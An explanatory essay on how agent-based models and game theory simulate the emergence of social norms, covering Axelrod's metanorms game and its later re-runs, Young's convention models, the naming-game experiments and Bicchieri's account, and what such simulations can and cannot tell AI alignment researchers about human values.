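# Simulating Human Norms: Agent-Based Models, Game Theory and Their Use in AI Alignment

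## Norms, simulations and the alignment problem

Simulating human norms means building an artificial society, usually in software, and recording which rules of behaviour its members come to follow. Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes them as the unplanned result of individuals' interactions. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Cristina Bicchieri (2014) notes that we usually cannot tell how or in what circumstances a given norm evolved. Simulation partly overcomes this problem because a researcher can restart the society from the same point, change a single rule and compare the results.

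Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, have their own reason to care about such models: norms are everywhere and seem to be an easy source of information about what people want. Whether they are depends partly on the differences between four words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### Norms, conventions, values and preferences

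A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group usually follow and expect of one another, and often punish each other for breaking. *Simulation and NorMAS*, a survey of norm simulations by Balke, Cranefield and colleagues, acknowledges that the field has no single agreed definition, but picks out expectations and punishment as the two most important features. Expectations separate a norm from a habit that many people happen to share. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, for example, but not because their neighbours do. A sanction is a punishment, or a reward that serves the same purpose, and can be as slight as a raised eyebrow.

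A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, where another regularity would have served as well or nearly so. Driving on the right is the stock example. David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls it arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis required that an alternative regularity could have served the same purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), later writers treat this arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and one concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional.

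Values are less directly tied to behaviour than norms are. A value is what a person holds to be important or good. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, and norms as usually concerning particular actions, objects or situations. People also rank their values. Most actions serve one value at the expense of another, so they reflect trade-offs, for instance between self-direction (independence of thought and action) and security.

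A preference is narrower because it is one agent's comparison of two things, of the form "A prefers X to Y". In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices, without any reference to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that economists have largely not followed him. His definition matters for simulation because it would make a record of people's choices a record of their preferences.

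Suppose an accountant wears a tie to the office but dislikes it. The tie is partly a convention, since another garment could have marked a person as ready for business. It is also a norm, because colleagues expect it and the manager comments when someone isn't wearing one. The accountant's preferences depend on the options being compared. Alone in the building on a Saturday, the accountant prefers an open collar to a tie. On Monday the accountant prefers wearing a tie to having an awkward conversation, and Monday's choice reveals only this second preference. The accountant may value a secure job a good deal without valuing formal dress.

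A camera in the lobby would show the accountant and the colleague who loves ties both wearing one, but it would not show their reasons. Bicchieri makes a similar point about the skullcap. A very religious person may wear one as a compact with God, regardless of what others do. In that case, wearing it is not a convention for that person, even if everyone on the street wears one.

Bicchieri reports that many social psychology studies have found no link between what people personally think is right and what they do. Behaviour is more consistently linked to what people believe their group thinks is right, even among those who are indifferent or opposed to the behaviour. People can also be wrong about what their group thinks. In a 1972 study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, every landlord in the sample was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed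 that only half of other landlords would be.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Most simulations of norms use situations from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game specifies the players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of moves. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes the outcome.

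The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two suspects separately, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences. Staying silent is cooperation, and confessing is defection. The table below shows the payoffs that many simulations use, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

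| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Either way, you do better to defect. The other player can reason the same way, and then you each get 1 when you could each have had 3 by cooperating.

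Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing their own move alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could defect and raise their payoff from 3 to 5. The same result holds for any payoffs in which a lone defector does best, followed by mutual cooperators, then mutual defectors, then a lone cooperator. Modellers often also require mutual cooperation to pay each player at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator receive, a condition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Here that average is 2.5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate.

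People do not always play the equilibrium strategy that a game's incentives predict. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash replied that this did not contradict the theory of a single round, because a long series of rounds is a different game. A player who expects to meet the same partner again can reward or punish that partner's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod later built punishment directly into a simulated society.

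The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Two other games appear often in the literature.

In a coordination game, players do well if their choices fit together and badly if they do not. For example, two friends may want to dine together but not mind which of two restaurants they go to. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, and because the payoffs are equal, the friends have no reason to favour one over the other.

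In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally among all members, regardless of who paid. If four players share a pot that doubles, each player gets back only half a coin for every coin they put in. Each therefore does best by paying nothing, though all four would double their money if everyone paid in everything they had.

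Lewis modelled conventions as equilibria of coordination games. Norms of cooperation are harder to model this way, because in a social dilemma, expecting everyone else to cooperate tempts a player to defect. Payoffs also record only how much a player likes an outcome, and as Bicchieri notes, game theory cannot explain why the player likes it. The accountant's payoff for wearing the tie on Monday would be high, but it would be just as high for the colleague who loves ties.

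### Growing a pattern

An equilibrium analysis picks out the outcomes that would last once a group had reached them. It is less informative about how a large and varied population gets there, or whether it does. Agent-based models address that question. An agent-based model is a program in which many individual agents follow rules and interact, so that a researcher can observe group patterns instead of assuming them. The program runs in a loop:

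1. Set up the agents. The researcher decides how many there are, where they stand or whom they know, what each can do and what rule each follows.
2. Let them interact. Agents meet neighbours or random partners and, for example, play one round of a game.
3. Update them. Each agent may move, copy a more successful neighbour or change its strategy in the light of its last payoff.
4. Repeat, often for thousands of rounds, and then run the whole program again with different random draws.
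5. Measure the group: how many agents now follow the same pattern, how quickly it spread, whether it lasted.

Balke and colleagues give several reasons why agent-based models suit the study of norms. Agents can differ from one another, whereas equations tend to average a population's characteristics. The models show temporary states as well as final ones, and do not assume an equilibrium that a real population would never reach. Many of the processes behind a norm, such as recognising it or deciding to punish a breach, happen inside individual heads, and equations about the whole group do not represent them.

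Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, shows the method at its simplest. Schelling scattered two kinds of coin, representing two groups of residents, at random on squared paper and left some squares empty. A resident is content if a modest share of its neighbours on adjoining squares, say a third, belong to its own group. Otherwise, it moves to an empty square that meets this condition. Each move changes the mix of neighbours in both the old and new locations, which can cause other residents to move. After enough moves, the residents usually end up in solid blocks, far more divided than any of them required.

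In the 1990s, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built Sugarscape, a simulated grid on which sugar grows in some places and not in others. Agents look around, walk to the best sugar they can see, eat some and store the rest. Epstein (1999) reports that this produced a skewed distribution of wealth, in which a few agents hold far more than most, although no rule in the program specifies inequality. His general method is to place varied agents in a suitable environment and let them follow simple local rules, and so "grow" the large-scale pattern "from the bottom up". On this view, a social scientist who cannot grow a pattern has not yet explained it.

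A model that reproduces a pattern shows that its rules are enough to produce it, but other rules might be enough as well. In Bicchieri's account of reciprocity, for example, a society may contain several strategies for dealing with people who betray trust, from mild to harsh, and all of them together produce the same visible result, in which almost everyone trusts and reciprocates. Schelling's segregation model shows even more clearly how inferring people's wishes from their behaviour can go wrong. An observer who saw only the finished blocks would probably infer that the residents wanted to live apart, even though most of them would have been content in a mixed street.

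### The alignment problem

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines AI alignment as ensuring that AI systems reliably do what humans want. It splits the work into finding a satisfactory definition of human values, gathering data that fits the definition, and finding learning algorithms that generalise well from the data. Simulated societies are mostly relevant to gathering data, though using them still requires a definition of human values.

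Values are hard to write down as rules, partly because they come mixed with facts. A rule that mentions gender works only if the system can recognise gender, and the paper cites a finding that commercial classifiers with a 1 per cent error rate on white men failed on up to 34 per cent of black women. People can also judge a case correctly without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. Values also differ between cultures, legal systems and situations, so no list would hold everywhere.

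The paper's alternative is to ask people many questions and train a system on the answers. But people are slower and more expensive to question than computers, they have biases, and they lack expertise on many of the relevant topics. The wording of the question also matters. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. Asking earlier participants how much the second player should return can reveal what their community considers correct, while asking how much most players do return may not. A system trained only on behaviour would learn only what most players do. Companies made the same error with news feeds when they trained them on clicks as a proxy for readers' considered preferences.

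The paper and Schwartz also use "human values" in almost opposite senses. The paper means a person's full set of detailed preferences, explicitly not broad goals such as happiness or loyalty, while Schwartz means goals general enough to hold across situations. The paper also calls for correcting those preferences through reflection, to reach the answers people would give with more knowledge, fewer biases and longer to think. A norm, simulated or real, reflects what a group does before any such correction, and it can be stable even if it is unjust.

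### Two uses of simulation, and a chain of inference

Alignment researchers use artificial societies in two quite different ways. One is as evidence about people. The agents stand in for humans, and the researcher hopes to learn about human norms or values without questioning thousands of people. The agents may be coins that follow a single rule or language-model agents, which are simulated people whose words and choices come from a large language model. This approach fails if the agents differ from people in the respect that matters.

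The other use is to test or train AI systems, which may themselves be the agents in the simulation. A developer might put several hundred AI negotiators in a simulated market to find out whether they keep their agreements, or train them there until they do. Balke and colleagues describe a related practice among researchers who design norms for software agents and use simulations to compare the designs. The systems' behavior in such a market has to carry over to the settings where they will work, but the market need not closely resemble a human one. Some projects combine the two uses by training an AI system among simulated humans, so both requirements apply.

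An argument that uses a simulated norm as evidence of what people value, and then uses that evidence to shape an AI system, has five stages. Suppose a researcher wants to build an office assistant that respects the staff's values.

1. The researcher writes the agents' rules. Each simulated employee wears what most of its neighbours wore the day before and frowns at anyone who dresses differently.
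2. A simulated norm appears. After some hundreds of rounds nearly every agent wears a tie. It may be a discovery, or it may follow from the way the researcher set the frowning rule, and the test is whether it survives other reasonable rules.
3. The researcher compares the simulation with real people and finds that in actual offices of this kind nearly everyone wears a tie. The totals agree. They would also agree if the real employees were obeying a written order from the manager.
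4. From the match, the researcher concludes that the staff value formal dress. The comparison covered clothing, however, and the simulated employees had no likes or dislikes for it to cover.
5. The developer builds the conclusion into the assistant, which then reminds the accountant to put on a tie, even on a Saturday.

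## Norms enforced by punishment

In 1986, Axelrod published a simulation of a society with punishment. His definition of a norm includes regular behaviour and punishment but not expectations, so the simulated agents need no beliefs about each other, and two numbers describe each one. Other researchers have since rebuilt the program several times and found that its best-known result depends on details that Axelrod had no reason to think important.

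### The norms game

Twenty agents play the game. Each has a level of boldness, which governs how readily it defects, and a level of vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Axelrod stored each trait in three bits, which gives eight levels from 0/7 to 7/7, and drew the starting levels at random. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, describe a round, in which every agent gets one opportunity to defect:

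1. The program draws a number S between 0 and 1. S is the chance that any given one of the other agents will see the defection, and the agent with the opportunity knows it.
2. The agent defects if its boldness is higher than S. It then gains the temptation payoff, T = 3, and each of the other 19 agents suffers the hurt payoff, H = -1. If the agent cooperates, no scores change.
3. Each of the other agents sees the defection with probability S, and an agent that sees it punishes with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Punishment costs the defector 9 points (P = -9) and the punisher 2 (E = -2).

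Taking a colleague's milk from the office fridge has roughly this structure. The thief gains, everyone else loses a little, the risk of being caught depends on who is in the kitchen, and telling the thief off is unpleasant for both people.

Each generation lasts four rounds. Agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Galan and Izquierdo add or remove agents at random to keep the number at 20, since Axelrod did not specify a method. During copying, each of the population's 120 bits has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, so slightly more than one mutation happens per generation on average. This process can represent either births and deaths or people imitating whoever is doing well.

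If every agent is fully vengeful, it punishes every defection it sees. A defector can then expect 19 × S punishments of 9 points each, so its expected payoff is 3 - 171S. Each bystander loses 1 point from the defection and, on average, 2S from punishing it, so its expected payoff is -1 - 2S. The defector's expected payoff exceeds a bystander's by 4 - 169S, which is positive only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent.

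A defector can lose points and still outscore the other agents. If S is 2 per cent, a defector expects to lose 0.42 points and would have done better not to take the milk. But each bystander expects to lose 1.04 points, so selection favours the defector. Galan and Izquierdo point out that evolution depends on relative payoffs, whereas a Nash equilibrium depends on whether a player can raise its own payoff.

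### Why costly punishment erodes

The threat of punishment works only while enough agents are vengeful, and vengeful agents reduce their own payoff when they punish. An agent that obeys the norm but leaves punishment to others gets the same protection without that loss. This is called second-order free riding.

Punishing a single rival can still improve an agent's relative score, because the punisher loses 2 points and the rival loses 9. Galan and Izquierdo give the example of a population with no boldness or vengefulness, apart from two agents that always defect. Either of the two would become the top scorer by starting to punish the other. The advantage disappears as defectors multiply. An agent that punishes five of them loses 10 points, while each of the five loses 9. If it punishes all 19 other agents, it loses 38 points and each of them still loses only 9.

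To find where the population would settle, Galan and Izquierdo looked for evolutionarily stable states, in which all agents expect the same payoff. If any single agent changes its strategy, it expects a lower payoff than the others, whose payoffs remain equal to one another. If boldness and vengefulness can take any value between 0 and 1, the norms game has only one such state, with boldness at 1 and vengefulness at 0, so everyone defects at every opportunity. Each agent gains 3 points per round from its own defection and loses 19 from everyone else's, for a total of -16. If everyone cooperated, each would score 0. But if only one agent stopped defecting, it would score -19 and the others would score -15.

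Axelrod ran the program five times, for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with low levels of both, and one with the norm more or less in place. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Five runs with three different outcomes were weak evidence for this, but Galan and Izquierdo confirmed it by running the game 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. The norm collapsed almost every time.

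Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, tracked how boldness and vengefulness changed within individual simulation runs. At first vengefulness averages about one half, so bold agents are punished and die out. With few defectors left, occasional punishments still lower the punishers' own scores, so vengefulness falls as well. In one run, defection stayed rare until around the 60th generation, when a mutation produced a bold agent that nobody punished, and its descendants took over. Axelrod's runs of 100 generations probably stopped at different points in this sequence.

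### Metanorms

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires people to punish those who fail to punish a breach. If an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the other 18 agents, not counting the defector, may notice, again with probability S. An agent that notices punishes the lenient agent with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The payoffs are the same as before, -9 for the lenient agent and -2 for the one that punishes it.

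When everyone else is fully vengeful, an agent that lets a defection pass loses 18 × 9 × S, or 162S, on average, while one that punishes it loses 2. Punishing is therefore the better choice whenever S is above 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. Axelrod again ran the program five times for 100 generations, and this time the norm became established in all five runs. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

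No agent in the program is punished for failing to enforce the metanorm. Agents could therefore free ride by punishing thieves but not those who let thieves go unpunished. Axelrod ruled this out by using a single number, vengefulness, for both kinds of punishment. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* gives the willingness to punish leniency a separate value, and selection then drives that value to a minimum. Galan and Izquierdo also doubt that the norm could last if the two kinds of punishment were not linked. Axelrod's result thus assumes that people who punish offenders will punish lenient bystanders just as readily.

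### The 2005 re-run

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, as they had done with the norms game. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed over longer periods. Mahmoud and colleagues put the share of collapsed runs at nearly 70 per cent.

The metanorms game has two evolutionarily stable states. One is the old state of general defection. In the other, vengefulness is 1 and boldness is 4/169 (about 2.4 per cent), the value of S, the chance of being seen, below which defection is worthwhile. The norm's success makes this second state fragile. Agents defect only when S is tiny, so an agent that lets a defection pass is also unlikely to be caught. Averaged over the defections it would see, an agent loses about 2.6 points by being lenient and 2 by punishing. If boldness falls below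 about 1.9 per cent, an agent loses fewer points by being lenient. As lenient agents spread, fewer agents punish leniency, which reduces the loss further. Eventually boldness becomes worthwhile again, and the norm collapses.

Chance also matters. The lowest level of boldness above zero is 1/7, far higher than 4/169, so a population with an established norm often has no defections. Every agent then has the same score whatever its vengefulness, so vengefulness drifts according to which agents happen to leave copies. A bold mutant that appears after a long downward drift meets little punishment. Restoring the norm is much harder, because a lone vengeful mutant among defectors has to do all the punishing itself and loses points each time.

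The starting conditions that Axelrod mentioned do not affect the share of time that the program spends in each state over the long run, because mutation can turn any population into any other in a single step, however improbable. A technical note, *Axelrod's metanorms models*, adds that this would not hold without mutation, since a population in which all agents shared one strategy could never change. When Mahmoud and colleagues switched mutation off, the first generation determined the outcome. Some populations stayed both bold and vengeful permanently, with agents constantly defecting and punishing each other.

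It is debatable whether the long run matters. With Axelrod's settings, the collapse takes about 300,000 generations. If people imitated their successful colleagues once a week, that would be nearly 6,000 years, much longer than a workplace is likely to keep the same rules. Galan and Izquierdo acknowledge the objection. They reply that the model does not specify how much real time a generation represents, and that whether metanorms can prevent a collapse or only delay it is a question about the long run. Their case is stronger where a change to the model makes the collapse happen sooner.

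### Changing the assumptions

In one round of Axelrod's model, an agent can gain at most 3 points from defecting, but it can lose up to 171 points for that defection and up to 3,078 for not punishing other agents' defections. Galan and Izquierdo tested a milder metanorm by dividing both of its payoffs by ten, to -0.9 for the lenient agent and -0.2 for the agent that punishes it. In a separate test, they raised the temptation payoff from 3 to 10.

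For each version, the table compares the payoff an agent loses by being lenient with the payoff it loses by punishing. It assumes that all agents are fully vengeful and that boldness is at the level below which defection yields a net gain.

| Payoffs | Defection pays when S is below | Average cost of letting a defection pass | Cost of punishing it | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
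| Axelrod's | 4/169 (2.4%) | 2.6 | 2 | Norm usually collapses, but slowly |
| Milder metanorm | 4/169 (2.4%) | 0.26 | 2 | Norm collapses quickly |
| T = 10 | 11/169 (6.5%) | 7.0 | 2 | Norm holds in almost all runs |

Galan and Izquierdo consider the milder payoffs more realistic. They cite Yamagishi and Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues who don't complain about it. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues object in an earlier paper, *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, that the collapse was bound to happen, because an agent now loses more by enforcing the norm than by being punished for not enforcing it. This is true and explains the result well, but it does not make Axelrod's payoffs any more realistic.

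When the temptation to defect is higher, agents defect more often, even when others are fairly likely to see them. Lenient agents are then caught failing to punish defectors, which keeps vengefulness high. A norm that people are often tempted to break may therefore be easier to maintain than one they rarely test. Reducing the punishment for defection has much the same effect.

Galan and Izquierdo also tried three other rules for choosing which agents leave copies. All three fit the general idea that successful strategies spread, but they involve more chance than Axelrod's rule, and the added chance lets vengefulness drift further before the next defection. In one of them, the random tournament, the program draws two agents, copies the one with the higher score and repeats this 20 times. Under this rule, the norm collapsed quickly and almost never recovered.

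Even the treatment of ties affects the results. When nobody defects, all scores are equal and the standard deviation is zero, so every agent is "at least one standard deviation" both above and below the average, and Axelrod's rule is unclear. Galan and Izquierdo made two copies of every agent and removed half of the copies at random. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a generation in which this alone cut average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55. When they made one copy of each agent instead, only 12.8 per cent of 1,000 long runs ended in collapse. The tie rule may not explain the whole difference from 70 per cent, because the two programs also seem to handle mutation differently. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a 1 per cent chance of flipping one bit when an agent reproduces, whereas Galan and Izquierdo give every bit its own 1 per cent chance.

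The mutation rate also affects whether the norm survives. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the rate to 0.1 per cent, the norm collapsed after about 25,000 generations instead of 300,000. Frequent mutations keep producing occasional bold agents, whose defections expose lenient agents to punishment. When mutations are rare, vengefulness has longer to drift. Mahmoud and colleagues also found more collapses at 0.1 per cent, in 40 per cent of their runs, but none in 1,000 runs at 0.01 per cent. Their tie rule may explain the lack of collapses at the lower rate, because under it a population without defections copies itself exactly, so vengefulness can change only through mutation.

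### What the model can establish

One program like Axelrod's is enough to show that a mechanism can work under stated conditions. With his payoffs, his selection rule and a single trait controlling both kinds of punishment, agents can maintain a norm for thousands of generations without any central authority. The broader claim that metanorms sustain cooperation in general covers every reasonable way of programming the idea, so a few equally reasonable programs in which the norm collapses would refute it.

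Galan and Izquierdo recommend that modellers run a program many times and for long periods, vary its parameters widely, check the simulation against mathematical analysis, and remember that any program is only one version of a more general idea. They do not intend this as a criticism of Axelrod, since the computing power for such tests did not exist in 1986.

To show that a real norm survives for the same reason as the simulated one, researchers would have to observe whether people punish others for being lenient, how severely they do so, and whether the same people also punish offenders. Re-running the simulation cannot provide this evidence. The model is even less informative about values, because its agents obey the norm only when they are likely to be caught, and compliance out of fear is poor evidence of what people think is right.

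### Metanorms on networks

In Axelrod's game every agent can watch every other, which is plausible in an office kitchen but not in a city. In *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011) placed 50 agents on networks and let them punish only agents they were directly linked to. A defection still hurt everyone. Punishing a lenient agent required a triangle of links, because the punisher had to be linked to both the lenient agent and the defector. They generated 6,000 networks of several standard types and ran each simulation for 50,000 generations.

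They counted the norm as established when average boldness was at most 1/7 and average vengefulness at least 6/7, and as collapsed when boldness was at least 6/7 and vengefulness at most 1/7. The simulations spent almost all their time in one of these two states, but the share of each varied between networks. The norm was collapsed 95 per cent of the time on one network, about half the time on another, and 5 per cent of the time on a third.

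The number of triangles (three agents all linked to each other) and the average number of links per agent accounted for much of the variation between networks. More triangles helped the norm when the average number of links was held fixed, while more links hurt it when the number of triangles was held fixed. A likely reason is that every link gives an agent another neighbour to punish for violations, but only triangles supply third parties who can punish the agent for failing to do so.

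The norm sometimes took hold on sparse networks where the mathematical analysis had ruled it out, possibly because it could start in small dense clusters. Galán and colleagues had agents copy successful neighbours, which differs from Axelrod's selection rule, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from the original game.

### Agents that learn instead of evolving

Some later researchers have replaced Axelrod's simple agents with language models. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) gives boldness and vengefulness scores to agents run by GPT-4, and *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) compares punishment strategies among similar agents, though such simulations have their own weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the simple agents but had them learn instead of evolve, because they were thinking of file-sharing networks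 and wireless sensors, where no one can replace an unsuccessful participant with a copy of a successful one.

In the first simulations, poorly performing agents copied the strategy of the top scorer. The norm was in place after 100 steps but had collapsed by one million. The top scorer is often an agent that let a defection pass and wasn't punished for it, and a strategy that works for one lucky agent fails when everyone adopts it. When agents instead copied a randomly chosen agent with an above-average score, the norm survived in every run.

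In Axelrod's game, an agent can punish a colleague for leniency without having seen the original offence. Mahmoud and colleagues made the rule more realistic by requiring the agent to have seen both the offence and the leniency, and the norm had collapsed by the end of every long run. This requirement reduces the average penalty for leniency from 162S to 162S². When S is 2 per cent, the penalty falls from 3.2 points to less than 0.1, while an agent still loses 2 points by punishing.

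Their final version does not use copying. Each agent keeps separate tallies of what it has gained or lost by defecting, by punishing and by failing to punish. An agent with a below-average score usually moves its boldness and vengefulness one level up or down according to these tallies, and occasionally picks new levels at random. With this rule the norm held in all runs, even when agents had to see the original offence. Mahmoud and colleagues credit the small steps, which prevent a single lenient agent from changing the whole population at once. Another cause may be that the algorithm raises an agent's vengefulness when its tallies for punishing and for failing to punish are equal, for example because it has done neither.

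## Norms as conventions and shared expectations

Axelrod's agents obey a norm only when others are likely to see and punish them. Many real norms don't need this threat. If you drive on the wrong side of the road, or give a word your own meaning, you suffer for it even if nobody disapproves. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, the economist Peyton Young (2015) observes that where people only want to coordinate, nobody has to punish deviants, because people who fail to coordinate are already worse off.

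Other norms last because breaking them sends the wrong signal, as when an American politician leaves off the flag lapel pin, or because they settle a difficult question, such as when to retire. In the early 1960s the United States changed its pension rules so that people could expect roughly the same benefits whether they retired at 62 or 65, yet retirements still clustered at 65 well into the 1990s. Young uses the word "norm" for all of these cases, including those that Lewis would have called conventions, because they share a feedback loop in which each person has more reason to conform as more people do.

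### Young's model of conventions

In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) showed how people with little information and only modest powers of reasoning could settle on a convention. The model repeats these steps:

1. The program draws players from a large population to play a coordination game.
2. Each player looks at a random sample of the moves that others made in recent rounds.
3. The player assumes that its partner will behave like the sample and chooses its best reply, the move with the highest expected payoff.
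4. Occasionally the player makes a random move instead, through inattention, curiosity or whim.
5. The new moves enter the record and the oldest ones drop out of it.

The statistician Shalizi, reviewing Young's book on the subject, points out that these agents need to know their own payoffs but nothing about anyone else's.

Suppose you and your colleagues arrange meetings either through a shared online calendar (A) or by phone (B). The calendar works very well if both people use it and is useless otherwise. Phoning works tolerably with anyone. The table shows your payoffs.

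| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 4 | 0 |
| **You play B** | 2 | 3 |

If a share p of the others play A, your expected payoff is 4p from playing A and 2p + 3(1 - p), or 3 - p, from playing B. A is the better reply only if 4p > 3 - p, which requires p to be above 60 per cent. It is an equilibrium for everyone to play A or for everyone to play B, but everyone is better off when all play A.

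Without mistakes, the population would stay with whichever convention it reached first. Suppose that each player samples nine past moves and that everyone currently plays A. If a player's sample contains four mistaken Bs, only 56 per cent of it is A, and the player switches to B. That move then enters the record and can lead others to switch. A player needs six mistaken As in its sample to switch back from B. If a player makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, four particular mistakes have a probability of one in 100 million and six have a probability of one in a trillion. The population is therefore roughly 10,000 times as likely to move from A to B as from B to A, and over the long run it spends nearly all its time at B.

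This ratio becomes more lopsided as mistakes become rarer. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero. Here only B is stochastically stable. B is also the risk-dominant convention, meaning the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play A or B (2.5 points on average, against 2 for A). In symmetric games with two moves, the risk-dominant convention is the stochastically stable one even if another convention would give everyone more points.

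B has the advantage because it earns 2 points against A. If phoning a calendar user earned nothing, A would be the better reply whenever more than 43 per cent of others played it, and rare mistakes would favour A. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) proved a general version. When players who fail to match get nothing, the long-run convention is efficient, meaning that no alternative would be better for everyone. The process also tends not to settle on very unequal conventions. In one example, husbands and wives each get 3 if they own property jointly, but if one spouse owns it all, that spouse gets 5 and the other gets 1. Joint ownership is stochastically stable because, under sole ownership, a few deviations are enough to make the spouse who gets 1 try something else. Young warns against taking the example too literally.

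An experiment by Edoardo Gallo, which Young describes, gives the model some support. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a seller over 17 tokens, and each buyer saw a sample of the seller's past demands to that buyer's contacts. The theory predicts that a group does worse if some members see very few past demands, because a few greedy ones are then enough to lower those members' expectations. As predicted, buyers with four contacts each demanded about 10 per cent more than buyers in a star-shaped network, where five of the six had only one contact. However, the seller was a computer program that followed Young's rule, so the experiment tested the theory only on the buyers.

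The long run in Young's model can be very long, because four rare mistakes must occur in one small sample, and Young acknowledges that the theory does not directly predict how fast real groups settle. History does show the expected pattern of long stability and sudden change. For example, foot binding was a norm in China for centuries and almost disappeared within a generation. But people campaigned against foot binding, whereas the mistakes in Young's model coincide by chance.

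### The naming game and committed minorities

The naming game is a coordination game in which agents have to agree on what to call something. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used it to study what happens when some members of a group deliberately refuse to conform. Their computer version, which they set out in the paper's supplementary materials, works as follows:

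1. Each agent remembers the last 12 names it has heard. At the start, all of them are the established name.
2. The program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
3. An ordinary speaker uses the name that appears most often in its memory. A committed speaker always uses the new name.
4. The hearer adds the name to its memory and forgets the oldest one.
5. The program picks another pair.

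This is Young's best reply in a game where all names are equally good. In a population of 1,000, with an average of 1,000 interactions per agent, the new name takes over completely if at least 24.2 per cent of agents are committed to it. Just below that level, the old name survives. Even a small minority would eventually win with unlimited time, but it would take too long to matter.

The tipping point depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

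| Version of the model | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| Agents remember 12 names | About 24% |
| Agents remember 4 names | Somewhat over 10% |
| Agents remember 100 names | About 40% |
| Each agent has only ten contacts | Slightly lower, but above 20% |
| New name pays twice as much as the old one | Under 10% |
| Speakers pick at random among names they have heard | About 10% |

The last row comes from an earlier model that differs from the first only in how ordinary agents choose a name. Both rules are plausible in theory, and deciding between them requires data on how people actually choose.

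Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members played in random pairs. Both players saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it. They gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents otherwise. Players learned only what their current partner had typed and did not know how large the group was.

Every group soon agreed on a name. Confederates of the researchers then typed a different one, such as "Mary", until the end. In the five groups where this committed minority was less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five, where the minority was between 25 and 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure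 and success.

The researchers estimated the length of people's memory from earlier experiments before they made their prediction, so they did not simply fit the model to the result. The model also predicted about 80 per cent of individual choices. But the evidence for a threshold at exactly 25 per cent is thin. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, and the model allows a range of 20 to 30 per cent for sessions this short. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value.

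The players also had no reason to care whether the face was called Mary, whereas people are often attached to their customs. A real campaigner loses out whenever a match fails, while the confederates were following instructions. The model can represent attachment as a higher payoff for the old name, and a committed minority can still get its own name adopted when that payoff is twice as high. It is harder to say whether attachment to a religious or moral custom works like a higher payoff. Researchers have since run the naming game with language models instead of people.

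### Conditional preferences

Young's agents form expectations about what others will do, but not about what others think they should do. Bicchieri's account of social norms requires both. People follow a norm, and prefer to, if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). The accountant from the first section wears a tie because they believe that their colleagues wear ties and think they should too. If either belief changed, the accountant might stop wearing one.

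In 2006 Bicchieri proposed a way to write this into an agent's utility, the number that the agent tries to make as large as possible:

utility = payoff - k × (largest loss that a breach causes to anyone but the offender)

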